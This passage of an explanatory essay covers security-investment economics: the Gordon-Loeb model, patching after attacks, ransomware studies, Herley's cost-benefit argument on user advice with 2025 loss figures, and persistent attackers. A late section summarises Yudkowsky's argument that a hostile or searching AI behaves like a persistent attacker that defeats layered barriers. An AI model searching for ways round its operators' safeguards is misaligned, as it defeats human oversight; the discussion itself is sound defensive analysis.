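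The general lesson is therefore weaker than the famous number. A firm shouldn't spend more than its expected loss, and it should usually stop before the risk reaches zero. Where it should stop depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think the formulas Gordon and Loeb chose for this relationship describe any real threat. He also notes that the model counts only the drop in an attack's chance of success, although security spending can make attacks more expensive too. The higher cost may deter a thief who needs a profit from attacking at all, which would make the spending worth more to the firm than the model allows.

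### When an attack is almost certain to succeed

In the last row of the table, where v = 0.9, the firm expects to lose $900,000 and still does best to spend nothing, because under the exponent formula protection works badly on very vulnerable information. The first $100,000 would lower the chance of a successful attack from 90% to 81%, which cuts the expected loss by only $90,000. At v = 0.5, the same sum lowers the chance from 50% to 25% and cuts the expected loss by $250,000. The best amount to spend peaks at about $268,000 when v is around 0.76, then falls quickly, reaching zero just below v = 0.9.

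Gordon and Loeb concluded that a firm may do better to focus on moderately vulnerable information, because extremely vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect.

The model allows for a single attack, which either succeeds or fails. An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get in eventually, so treating the whole campaign as one attack pushes v towards 1. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eleven succeeds is 91%. Under the exponent formula, a firm facing persistent attackers may therefore rationally stop spending on the asset, even though the threat to it has grown.

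Under the fraction formula, by contrast, the best spending keeps rising with v and reaches about $216,000 when an attack is certain to succeed without new protection. Whether a firm should give up therefore depends on how well protection works against an attacker who would otherwise almost always get in, and neither formula is based on data about such attackers.

A firm that gives up on protecting an asset could still avoid leaving it exposed by deleting the data or disconnecting the machine. Gordon and Loeb mention the extreme case of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, whose contents nobody can steal or use. The model doesn't include these options, so it can't show whether they would be cheaper than accepting the loss.

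### Waiting to see where the attack comes

The firm in the Gordon-Loeb model makes one decision and knows how likely an attack is. Real firms can change their defences after an attack, and often don't know beforehand which weak point an attacker will use. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore studied this situation in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009).

In their model, a firm has several weak points, and an attacker repeatedly looks for the cheapest one to exploit, striking only if the gain exceeds the cost. The firm has some idea of which weak points are cheapest but can't be sure. After each successful attack, it learns which weak point was exploited and can repair it before the next round. The attacker then moves on to the next-cheapest, until no remaining weak point is worth attacking.

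Suppose a firm has ten weak points, each of which costs $30,000 to repair. An attacker could profitably exploit three of them, but the firm doesn't know which. Repairing all ten in advance costs $300,000. If each successful attack costs the firm $50,000, waiting for three attacks and then repairing those three points costs $240,000, so waiting is cheaper. Better information would save the firm the most, because it could repair the right three in advance for $90,000.

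If each attack does more than $70,000 of damage, the firm in this example should instead repair everything first. Böhme and Moore also found that early repairs become more attractive as the extra cost of upgrading defences after an attack rises. They conclude more generally that a firm can rationally underinvest even when effective defences exist and it can install them without anyone else's cooperation.

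A firm can wait for an attack before repairing its defences only if it survives the first attack and notices it. A theft of money usually shows up in the accounts, but the firm learns nothing from a spy who copies a design and leaves no trace.

There is some evidence on what firms do after an attack. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, compared 102 American organisations that publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 that hadn't, each matched to a victim of similar size in the same detailed industry category. A commercial database showed which security products each organisation had in 2018 and in 2022.

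The two groups had similar protection in 2018, but by 2022 the victims had broadened theirs more. Four types of product counted as core: firewalls, tools that control who can log in, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security alerts. Victims went from an average of 1.31 of these types to 1.91, while the comparison group fell from 1.41 to 1.37. Victims also went from covering 1.54 of the five security functions in a widely used American framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to covering 2.42, while the comparison group went from 1.51 to 1.93. Victims bought more products in total too, but the difference between the two groups' increases could not be distinguished from chance. Victims' purchases also shifted towards large, established vendors.

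This is consistent with firms waiting and then repairing, but also with other explanations. The victims may have misjudged the danger, or an insurer or a worried board may have demanded action after the attack. Repairing only the weak point the attackers used would not obviously broaden a firm's protection across several functions, which suggests that the victims changed their view of the risk more generally. The study doesn't show whether the new products prevented later attacks, so it is unclear whether buying them was a sensible correction or an overreaction.

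Hajizada and colleagues also found that only 2% of the business sites in the 2022 database had products covering all five functions, although nearly every site covered at least one. They call this troubling but note that the database may miss some products. Incomplete protection is normal in this data, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, since a small site may have little to lose.

### Good for the firm and good for society

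So far L has included only the firm's own losses. A breach also harms other people, and this externality leads the firm to underinvest.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the firm's customers stand to lose as much as the firm does. The firm still counts only its own loss, so L is $1,000,000 and it spends $124,000 under the fraction formula. If it counted everyone's losses, L would be $2,000,000 and the best spending would be about $216,000, which would lower the chance of a successful attack from 22% to 16%. The firm therefore underinvests by about $92,000. Even the level of spending that is best for society leaves defences incomplete, because beyond that point extra protection costs more than it saves everyone combined.

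The gap can be much larger. Under the exponent formula with v = 0.9, the firm spends nothing, but the best spending is about $607,000 once customers' losses are included. If persistent attackers make an asset so vulnerable that a firm rationally stops defending it, the firm's choice may then be furthest from what society needs.

Customers can rarely correct this themselves. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* describes them as fully dependent on the security decisions of the firms that hold their data, and notes that such dependence may justify government intervention to raise investment to the socially best level. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Optimal security investment*, use the economics of accident law to compare spending that prevents a breach with spending after one. They observe that policymakers have reason to minimise the combined costs of firms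 and consumers. If a law made the firm in the example pay its customers' losses, its own L would rise to $2,000,000, and it would choose to spend $216,000 out of self-interest.

Competition does little to improve security because buyers usually can't tell which products are secure, and so won't pay more for them. Anderson's 2001 paper explained the problem using the economist George Akerlof's well-known example of the used-car market. If half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which, buyers will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers learn that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends heavily on security can't easily prove it to customers. They see a higher price and a promise that every competitor also makes, so the company has little reason to keep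 spending.

Free riding also keeps spending down. If ten firms use the same free software, a $50,000 security review might save each of them $20,000. That would be $200,000 in total, but no firm would pay for the review alone, and each hopes another will pay. Herley's user with the password "abcdefg" is a similar free rider, safe because everybody else chose well.

A firm that makes itself a slightly harder target may send an opportunistic attacker to another firm. This protects the first firm at the other's expense, and society may be no safer for the money. Firms can therefore spend too much on precautions that only divert attacks and too little on those that stop attacks for everybody.

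### Whether precautions reduce attacks

All of these models assume that spending on security reduces the risk. This is hard to test because firms often buy protection after an attack, and firms that attract attackers buy more of it, so simply comparing firms with more and less protection can make precautions look harmful.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues ran into this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses in 2020 and 2021. Of the 2,500 firms surveyed, 2,020 answered. They reported which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had had to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more attacks.

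To isolate the effect of precautions, Gandal and colleagues needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that led firms to adopt precautions earlier but didn't affect attacks in any other way. They used guidance that Israel's cyber directorate issued in June 2017, well before the period the survey covered. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, 39% said they had implemented it fully. The researchers took full implementation as a sign of vigilance and used it to estimate the effect of extra precautions.

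The relationship then reversed. The researchers picked out six basic precautions:

- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication
- software that detects malware
- programs that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption of data, files and email

For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue and use e-commerce and cloud services, adopting all six reduced the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. In a separate estimate for the same type of firm, having 18 of the 20 precautions instead of 13 reduced it from 81% to 58%.

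These effects are large but uncertain. The standard error on the 38-point reduction implies a 95% range from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The method also depends on vigilance affecting incidents only through the listed precautions, but a vigilant firm might also train its staff better or notice more of the attacks against it. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an earlier attack, and argue that this would lead them to underestimate the effect.

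The survey doesn't show whether the six precautions are worth their cost. An "incident" was any attack the firm had to handle, including failed attempts, and only about 10% of firms with an incident reported harm. Some of the others may have been unable to estimate their losses. The researchers had no figures for what the precautions cost. A 38-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth $3,800 a year to a firm whose average incident cost $10,000, and $380,000 to one whose average incident cost $1 million. Only 37% of the firms had all six precautions, and without knowing what incidents and precautions cost each firm, nobody can say how many of the rest were making a mistake.

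Still, the result is evidence against one argument for low spending, that security products don't work well enough to be worth buying. The six precautions are easy to adopt, and the estimate suggests that they help the most exposed firms a great deal. The result gives those firms much less reason to leave their defences incomplete than it gives small firms with little online business, only about 20% of which had handled an attack.

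### What attacks cost the firm

The other missing number is L. Researchers have usually estimated it from the change in a firm's share price after it announces an attack. Some studies found lasting falls, others found no clear effect, and a few found that shares rose. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, which may differ from the firm's eventual losses.

Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, looked at company accounts instead. They matched the American public firms involved in 338 incidents between 2014 and 2025 with similar firms in the same industries that had not been attacked. They compared how the two groups' accounts changed from four quarters before each incident to four quarters after it.

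Two quarters after an attack, administrative and selling costs were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. For a firm that normally spends $500 million a quarter on these costs, the increase would be about $35 million in that quarter and about $90 million over the three quarters when it was clearest. Liabilities peaked at about 7% above the level expected without an attack, and some measures of earnings fell.

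The effects differ sharply by type of attack, which the averages do not show. After data breaches, liabilities rose by about 13% and firms invested in equipment and research, but operating income did not fall for long. After ransomware attacks, firms did not increase borrowing or investment to a comparable degree. Their operating income fell in the third and fourth quarters after the attack, as did the amounts customers owed them, which suggests that the attacks had interrupted business.

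Not all of this is a loss, because a firm that borrows to buy new equipment still has the equipment, and some of the purchases may be upgrades it would have needed anyway. The fall in earnings is a better sign of harm, but the study doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size. Earnings can be negative, so the researchers used a mathematical transformation whose results don't convert neatly into percentages. They also tested many items in the accounts over several quarters, and a few apparent effects could be due to chance. But attacked firms were also more likely to disappear from some of the balance-sheet data after an incident. If the worst-hit firms dropped out, as Mutallimov and colleagues suspect, the estimates for those items are too low.

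On balance, these costs weaken the claim that low spending is rational, at least for large public firms. A manager who relied on studies that found little movement in share prices would probably underestimate L. In the worked example, a firm that discovers L is $2 million instead of $1 million should raise its spending from $124,000 to $216,000.

The costs do not show that firms in general spend too little on security. Showing that would require knowing how often serious attacks happen, how much a given precaution reduces them and what it costs. If an attack costs a firm $90 million, a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point is worth at most $900,000 a year. The sample also contains only publicly known incidents at listed companies, so it leaves out small businesses and attacks that did too little damage to become public.

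Low security spending is harder to justify for society than for the firm, because company accounts record only the firm's own losses. Operating income held up after data breaches, but the people whose records were stolen also had losses. Those losses appear in the accounts only if the firm compensates its customers or loses their business.

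## The case that users are right to ignore most security advice

Following security advice mostly takes up ordinary users' time. They have to invent passwords, inspect web addresses and read warnings, and the people who write the advice rarely account for that effort. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users are sensible to ignore most of the advice. The average user loses very little money to the attacks in question, and the effort of following the advice would be worth more than the money it could save her.

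Herley counts this effort as an externality of cybercrime, because it falls on users and the criminal has no reason to care about it. Spam shows how large such losses can be. The campaign of 350 million emails described earlier made less than $3,000 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage.

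People who give advice can waste users' time in the same way. US-CERT, an American government cybersecurity team, offered users 51 tips, each with at least a page of text. Any one tip may be worth reading, but nobody is responsible for the time the whole list takes. Herley compares the advisers to villagers who overgraze a shared pasture. *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019) also describes users picking up security habits haphazardly from an overwhelming amount of advice.

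### Passwords, web addresses and certificate warnings

Websites commonly tell users to choose long passwords, mix in digits and symbols, avoid dictionary words, never write a password down, never share it, change it often and use a different one on every site. According to Herley, the average user had about 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so following the last rule alone would have meant remembering nearly four times as many passwords.

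Much of this effort does nothing to stop two of the main ways of stealing passwords. A thief who tricks a user into typing her password on a fake site, or who records her keystrokes, gets a strong password as easily as a weak one. Strength helps against guessing, but if a site locks an account after a few wrong guesses, a six-digit PIN is strong enough. A longer password matters mainly when a thief has stolen a site's password file and can make unlimited guesses on his own machine. Changing a password helps only if the user does it after the theft and before the thief tries to log in. Using separate passwords limits the damage when one site leaks. Herley thought this was a small gain for so much extra work, but he had no data on how often thieves try a password stolen from one site on another.

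Banks bear most of the direct losses. Regulation E limits an American customer's liability to $50 if she reports the loss within two days of discovering it, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

Herley estimated PayPal's fraud losses at $8.8 million a year and used that as a rough ceiling on what password advice could save. That is about 13 cents for each of PayPal's 70 million active users, or one minute's work at the minimum wage. The estimate is shaky because PayPal's security chief had given the fraud rate as 41 basis points (0.41%), but Herley wrote it as 0.49% and applied it to the company's revenue. If the rate referred to the much larger sums that PayPal handled for its customers, the losses were much larger too.

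Advice on spotting fake websites became harder to follow as phishers adapted. At first users only had to distrust addresses made of numbers. Phishers then registered misspelled names, such as PayPal with the digit 1 in place of the final letter, so users had to check the spelling. Next, phishers put a company's real address at the front of a longer one they controlled, and users had to learn which part of an address identifies the site's owner. Honest companies break the simple rules too. Bank of Ireland's online banking address, for example, didn't contain the bank's name.

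A user who learns all this will recognise some fake sites, but she can never be sure from the address that a site is safe. Her bank will probably refund any loss, so she may save no money. The bank may lose more to support calls than to theft. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, it would cost the bank $48 million, which is close to Herley's estimate of all American phishing losses.

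His third case concerns certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check that it has reached the right site. Browsers warn users when a certificate has expired or doesn't match the site's name, since either could mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection. Users must click through several screens to continue, which takes time and patience. Herley found no evidence that a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Honest sites with badly maintained certificates caused nearly all of the warnings. Most phishing sites used no certificate, so they set off no warning.

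This case is weaker than it looks, because the warnings may prevent some attacks. Herley himself suggests that phishers do without certificates to avoid setting off a warning, and nobody would find that benefit by looking for users whom a warning had saved. He accepts that browsers still need certificates, but objects that users see only false alarms and so have no reason to take the next warning seriously.

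### How much time the advice is worth

Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year and the number of adults online at 180 million. The loss per user is

$60 million / 180 million = $0.33 a year

At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a user earns 33 cents in about 2.8 minutes (Herley's figure of 2.6 comes from rounding). Advice that takes longer than that to follow each year costs more than it saves, even if it prevents all phishing and users bear every loss themselves.

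Victims also lose time. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year, and assumed that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the consequences. That averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. A user who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. If all 180 million users did this, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, compared with $96 million for the time victims lose.

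In general, advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in the user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Herley makes a slip in applying this. He writes that advice that halves the risk of phishing may take up to 0.36 seconds a day, but that is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely. For advice that halves it, the limit is 0.18 seconds. Adding the stolen money to the lost time gives a total of about five minutes per user per year, or less than a second a day.

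### The calculation with losses from 2025

Reported losses are now far larger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) recorded $20.877 billion in losses from complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years and Older* (2026) put the adult population at 269.8 million in July 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) reported that 96% of adults used the internet, which is about 259 million people. The losses come to about $81 per user, roughly 240 times Herley's 33 cents. At $7.25 an hour, advice that prevented all of these losses would be worth up to 11 hours of each user's time a year, or 110 seconds a day.

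Most of the increase comes from counting crimes other than phishing. Investment fraud made up 41% of the losses, and adding fake technical support, romance scams and the impersonation of officials brings the share to 60%. In these crimes the criminal usually persuades victims to send the money themselves, so a strong password doesn't help, and checking web addresses helps only sometimes.

The FBI classed $215.8 million, or 1% of the total, as losses to phishing and spoofing (posing as a legitimate company). But it gives each complaint only one crime type, so a theft that began with a phishing email may be counted as another crime. The table therefore adds other crimes in which stolen passwords or personal data may have played a part. One is business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a business contact's email account to divert a payment. The times in the table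 assume that the advice would prevent every loss in the row.

| Losses counted | Share of reported losses | Loss per online adult | Time worth spending per year | Time worth spending per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 1% | $0.83 | 7 minutes | 1 second |
| Also personal data breaches, identity theft, and card and check fraud | 10% | $7.72 | 64 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Also business email compromise | 24% | $19.48 | 2 hours 41 minutes | 27 seconds |
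| All reported internet crime | 100% | $80.61 | 11 hours 7 minutes | 110 seconds |

Advice on passwords, web addresses and certificates could therefore have prevented perhaps a quarter of the losses on a generous estimate, and probably much less. For example, many personal data breaches happen at companies whose customers could not have prevented them.

A minute a day is too much in every row but the last. If users' time is worth $14.50 an hour, a minute a day would cost the country about $22.8 billion a year, which is too much in the last row as well.

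Many victims never report their losses. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (beSpacific, 2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that the true total for 2025 was $148.2 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure. If the same multiple applied to every type of crime, advice that prevented all the losses in the second row would be worth 75 seconds a day at the minimum wage, and advice that prevented only phishing and spoofing would be worth eight seconds. Herley's conclusion about reading web addresses therefore holds if only losses classed as phishing count, but it is less certain if the advice also prevents many thefts recorded under other headings.

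### Ruinous losses and harm to other people

One objection to using averages is that most people lose nothing in a given year while a few lose a great deal. The average complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of $20,699. In about 4,700 complaints, thieves had taken over an account by posing as a bank's support staff, and the average loss was about $76,500. People reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, which is why they buy insurance. But a minute a day is worth $44 a year at the minimum wage, about 53 times the average loss to phishing and spoofing, and few people would buy insurance at that price. The objection is stronger when a quick precaution protects a large sum, such as a second login step on a retirement account.

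A careless user can also harm other people, for example when a thief takes over her email and defrauds her friends or her employer. Ignoring the advice can then be in her interest but not society's, as with Varian's hijacked computers. Herley partly answers this objection by adding up costs and losses across all users, including losses that one user's carelessness causes another. Employers can also prevent some of this harm by paying staff for the time it takes to check a payment request.

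Another weakness in Herley's calculation is that he treats current losses as the most that advice could save, when other people's precautions already keep those losses down, as they do for the user with the password "abcdefg". His argument is therefore a better reason to refuse new precautions than to abandon existing ones.

### Whether users' choices follow costs and risks

Users can be right to ignore security advice without having calculated anything. A person who clicks through warnings out of habit does as well as one who has worked out that they aren't worth reading, but if the risk changes, habit can lead her into a mistake.

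In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities* (2018), Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson tested whether people respond to costs and risks. They recruited 150 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each a simulated bank account that could hold up to $5 of real money. Participants had to log in every day for five days to keep or earn the full amount. At the start, they chose whether to turn on two-factor authentication, which meant entering a code from a text message at each login.

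The researchers told participants the chance that a simulated hacker would empty their account (1%, 20% or 50%) and the chance that the code would prevent this (50% or 90%). In the lowest-risk setting, the code saved an average of 2.5 cents, which was never worth the time it took. In the highest-risk setting, it saved an average of $2.25 and was always worth it. Choosing at random would have given the better expected result about 50% of the time. In the first round, 48% of the 125 people who completed it made the better choice. In the second, which used newly drawn odds, 58% of the 107 who completed both rounds did.

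Participants did better when the stakes were higher. In the highest-risk setting, 63% chose correctly in the first round and 75% in the second, compared with 33% and 46% in the lowest-risk setting. Many people in the lowest-risk setting were too cautious, because the mistake there was to turn the code on. People in these two settings turned it on about equally often in the first round (63% at the highest risk and 67% at the lowest), and a clear difference appeared only in the second (75% and 54%). This fits poorly with the researchers' statistical model, in which higher risk made people more likely to turn the code on in the first round. Each of the eight settings had only about 15 people, so neither result is firm.

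Habit was the best predictor, with people's first choice accounting for about 35% of the variation in their second. Adding the time each person had taken to sign up and log in raised this to 52%, and adding the risks and other conditions raised it to 61%. Users in this experiment responded somewhat to time and risk, but mostly repeated what they had done before. Real users might respond even less, because nobody tells them the odds.

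Redmiles and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Christin and colleagues, in which 43% of participants agreed to run an untrusted program on their computers for a dollar. The experiment can't show whether these people didn't care about the risk or judged that avoiding it was worth less than a dollar.

### When ignoring advice becomes a mistake

Ignoring security advice becomes a mistake if attacks become so common or harmful, or the advice so effective or quick to follow, that following it would save users more than the time it takes. Suppose the yearly chance of falling for phishing rises tenfold, from 0.37% to 3.7%, and each victim loses as much as before. On Herley's figures, the average user's losses, with money converted to time, would rise from five minutes a year to 50, or about eight seconds a day. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would still take seven times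 as much time as it could save. It would break even only if the chance rose about 73-fold, to 27% a year.

Less demanding precautions become worthwhile at a much lower risk of attack. Redmiles and colleagues estimated when two-factor authentication would be worthwhile for Mechanical Turk workers, assuming that it prevents half of all hacks. A worker who logs in daily and keeps $741 in the account benefits once the yearly chance of a hack exceeds 4.9%. If that chance rises from 1% to 10%, ignoring the advice becomes a mistake. A daily user with about $52 in the account would still be right to ignore it, because the chance would have to reach 68% for two-factor authentication to be worthwhile.

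The same advice can therefore suit some users and waste the time of others. In another of their calculations, a quarter of workers have a 20% chance of being hacked each year and the rest have a 1% chance. For every 1,000 workers, making everyone use the code would cost $275 of time a week and save $148. If only those who stood to gain used it, it would cost $32 and save $128. The researchers chose these risks arbitrarily, so the exact amounts mean little.

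More convincing attacks could also make the old advice less effective. Looking for spelling mistakes and generic greetings won't expose a well-written message that names the reader's real colleagues. Personal details made phishing far more effective in the experiment described earlier. The FBI has found scammers using AI to create fake profiles, cloned voices and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. Complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of $893 million in 2025, though that figure doesn't show how much AI contributed.

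Suppose a piece of advice used to prevent half of all successful phishing attacks but now prevents only one in 20. If attacks also become ten times as common, following the advice still saves the average user about 2.5 minutes a year, so the increased danger gives her no more reason to follow it.

Precautions that don't depend on spotting a fake would remain useful. A user can call her bank on the number printed on her card, or use software that won't enter a password on the wrong site. Herley also recommends withdrawing outdated advice and aiming the rest at the people most at risk. He praises a project that replaced known phishing pages with a short lesson, so that only people who had clicked on a phishing link spent time on it.

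These break-even points use an average chance of attack, which doesn't apply to someone an attacker has singled out. If she had a 50% chance of losing ten hours to an attack this year, a precaution certain to prevent it would be worth up to 49 seconds a day, not counting any money she might lose.

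## The case that a persistent attacker escapes these limits

The arguments for leaving defences incomplete all rely on averages, so they don't apply to a person or system that an attacker has singled out and won't give up on. Security researchers have long designed systems with that kind of attacker in mind, and some writers on AI expect a hostile AI system to behave the same way.

### The worst case in computer security

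Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, opened *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (2011) by saying that a secure system must withstand all possible attacks, including those its defender doesn't know about. Defenders have limited resources and usually prepare only for attacks they have heard of, so new kinds of attack are likely to succeed. One of his examples is an attack few designers would have anticipated, in which researchers chilled a computer's memory board to make it easier to capture secret encryption keys.

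Schneider wanted general laws about which classes of defence hold against which classes of attack, so that a defender could rely on a defence without predicting every attack. He wasn't asking for perfection, and compared security with medicine, where nobody expects disease ever to become a solved problem.

The textbook that advises protecting things in proportion to their value also contains a stricter rule, the *Principle of Easiest Penetration*. Under this rule, defenders should expect an intruder to use any available way in, which may not be the most obvious or the best defended. Strengthening one defence therefore does not stop an intruder who can get in another way.

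In *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) explained that security against ordinary criminals is relative. A criminal who wants a thousand credit card numbers doesn't care whose they are, so a firm is fairly safe if it is harder to rob than most others. The strict rule matters when an attacker wants that firm in particular, because then only the absolute level of its security counts. In a later essay, *Phishing Has Gotten Very Good*, Schneier wrote that no network is secure against an adversary with enough skill, money and motivation. He thought defenders had done well for so long mainly because most attackers were content with the least secure networks. Herley explains the low rate of harm in much the same way, but Schneier's point is that a chosen target can't take comfort from this explanation.

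Persistence is different from skill. In *Types of Attack* (2012), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, classified attackers by skill and, separately, by how focused they are on a particular victim. Spies may be both skilled and focused, but a mediocre attacker can also be dangerous if he makes enough attempts.

### The same argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connected this way of thinking to AI in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In it, a security professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, someone feeding it a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one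 deliberately. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes more from the search than from the attacker's hostility, because any process that systematically selects for an outcome can reach states that would almost never occur by accident.

A persistent attacker challenges the economic argument because much of what protects careless people in Herley's examples is the rarity of their mistakes. A mass attacker doesn't try a dog's name as a password because so few accounts use one. Someone trying to get into one particular account would try the dog's name along with everything else.

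Yudkowsky also doubts that adding layers of defence helps as much as it seems to. Suppose an engineer encrypts a password file, hides the key, encrypts the key, and continues until there are seven keys in seven places. An attacker who can read the disk directly may get all seven at once, so the hiding places aren't seven independent obstacles.

Yudkowsky wants engineers to remove the assumptions on which safety depends, rather than try to block every attack one by one. For example, a computer can store each password only as a one-way hash, a scrambled form that it can check but can't turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still lacks the passwords. Similarly, a self-improving AI should pause for human approval after a set amount of improvement, so that nobody has to guess how fast it might improve. It should also use only methods its operators have approved, rather than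 any method they haven't banned. Above all, Yudkowsky says, developers should never run an AI that searches for ways to hurt them and then rely on barriers to make the search fail.

The kilobyte example shows how a search can overcome rarity, but it doesn't include how long the search takes. If finding a bad input took a thousand years of computing, its rarity would still protect the program. A designer who follows Yudkowsky's advice and leaves out the dangerous search doesn't need to know how long it would take. That question is harder to avoid for people who have to decide whether to trust an existing system.

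In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's characters discuss systems so new that their designers have to invent their own security practices. A reader objected in the comments that companies would like to lose less money to fraud each year, but the losses are such a tiny part of their costs that they sensibly decline the elaborate precautions security experts recommend. The reader added that a hundredfold increase in fraud would put such companies out of business, but thought this unlikely. That bet is reasonable for fraudsters, whose numbers and abilities change fairly slowly, but less reasonable for a new kind of attacker, for which there is no record of annual losses.

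### When gain far exceeds cost

Herley's model includes an exception for persistent attackers, since the worst-case model applies again if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero. Herley also concedes that a defender's bounded effort is unlikely to defeat an unconstrained attacker who will use any means available. He replies that gains are always finite and costs are always above zero.

The reply is correct, but an attacker doesn't need infinite gain or zero cost. He needs only a gain that is large compared with the cost. If an attack succeeds with probability p and brings in G, it pays whenever

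p > C/G

Suppose Alice faces three kinds of attack that each cost $10 per attempt, and they succeed once in 10 attempts, once in 1,000 and once in 100,000. If success is worth $500, an attack pays only if it succeeds more than once in 50 attempts, so Alice can ignore the two less reliable ones. If success is worth $50,000, the threshold is once in 5,000, and she can ignore only the least reliable. At $5 million the threshold is once in 500,000, and she has to defend against all three. The worst-case model therefore becomes gradually more accurate as the ratio of gain to cost rises.

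Herley's evidence for non-zero costs also fits mass attacks better than attacks on one target. Costs limit spam because each message earns so little. The campaign described earlier made $0.000008 per email, so even a tiny cost per message mattered. The same cost wouldn't deter someone who stood to gain $1 million. Likewise, an attacker who wants only one victim doesn't care that his script would find fewer victims tomorrow.

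Other security researchers have argued that an attacker's gains can be practically unlimited. In *Turtles All The Way Down*, Peisert, Talbot and Bishop (2012) accept that one can estimate the value of hijacked computers or a spam campaign, but ask what a nuclear reactor or a missile guidance system is worth. They say the economic argument fails when the value is virtually limitless or when nobody can assign a meaningful one. For such systems they recommend special-purpose software that engineers have mathematically proved correct, despite the expense.

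Their argument needs one more step to refute Herley's. They describe what the system is worth to the people who depend on it, whereas the profit condition depends on what the attacker gains. A thief may gain nothing from attacking a reactor, however terrible its failure would be for everyone else. An enormous possible loss justifies more spending on defence, but it removes the limit on attackers only if some attacker wants the damage itself or can use the threat of it.

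### What changes when the target is fixed

Several parts of the profit calculation change once an attacker has settled on a target. Most obviously, he no longer has to search. Herley's selective thief needs very reliable signs to pick out rare viable targets, but how rare they are doesn't matter to an attacker who already knows whom he wants. The phantom bank accounts Herley proposed would waste a thief's time, but they wouldn't mislead someone who knows which account he is after.

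A persistent attacker still has to find a weakness that works. In Herley's population, there are 10,000 possible weaknesses and everyone has exactly one. If each attempt costs $20, finding one person's weakness takes about 5,000 attempts on average and costs about $100,000. Most people aren't worth that much to any attacker. When a target is worth that much, an attacker who works through the whole list is certain to succeed, and each failure leaves fewer weaknesses to try. After 9,000 failures, he expects to spend only about $10,000 more. He therefore has less and less reason to stop, as long as he knows that a weakness exists. If he only suspects that one does, repeated failure may convince him that he is wrong.

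A persistent attacker also doesn't move to another target when his chosen one improves its defences. Suppose a thief could steal $1,000 from either of two neighbours, at a cost of $100 for Alice or $150 for Bob. If Alice takes a precaution that raises the cost of robbing her to $200, the thief robs Bob. An attacker who wants only Alice and values success at $1,000 will pay the $200. Alice would have to raise his cost above $1,000 to deter him, so a cheap precaution that works well against a thief may do almost nothing against a persistent attacker.

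Defence still matters because it can make attacks more expensive or less likely to succeed. In a blog post on the Sony hack, tagged "advanced persistent threats", Schneier wrote that professional testers who imitate a determined attacker always get in. But he added that good security makes many attacks harder, more expensive and riskier, and may fully protect a target from attackers who lack enough skill.

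An attacker with a fixed target may not need to turn access into money. If he wants a file or control of a server, he does not need money mules, and banks cannot stop him by reversing transfers. Access is not always enough, though, because someone who wants to sabotage a factory still has to learn how its machines work.

### One attempt compared with a hundred

A persistent attacker can also let one success pay for many failures. Suppose each attempt costs C and has the same chance p of success, regardless of what happened before. If the attacker stops when he succeeds or after n attempts, his chance of getting in is

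1 − (1 − p)^n

Preparation can be a separate expense. Schneider noted in a draft textbook, *Schneider on Security* (2007), that designing an attack may cost a very different amount from launching it. If F is the cost of preparing the attack, the average profit is

[1 − (1 − p)^n]·(G − C/p) − F

If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, a success costs C/p on average. For example, an attack that works once in 50 attempts takes an average of 50 attempts.

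The table compares hypothetical attackers who differ only in how soon they give up. Each spends $10,000 preparing the attack and $100 per attempt, and each attempt has a 2% chance of bringing in $50,000.

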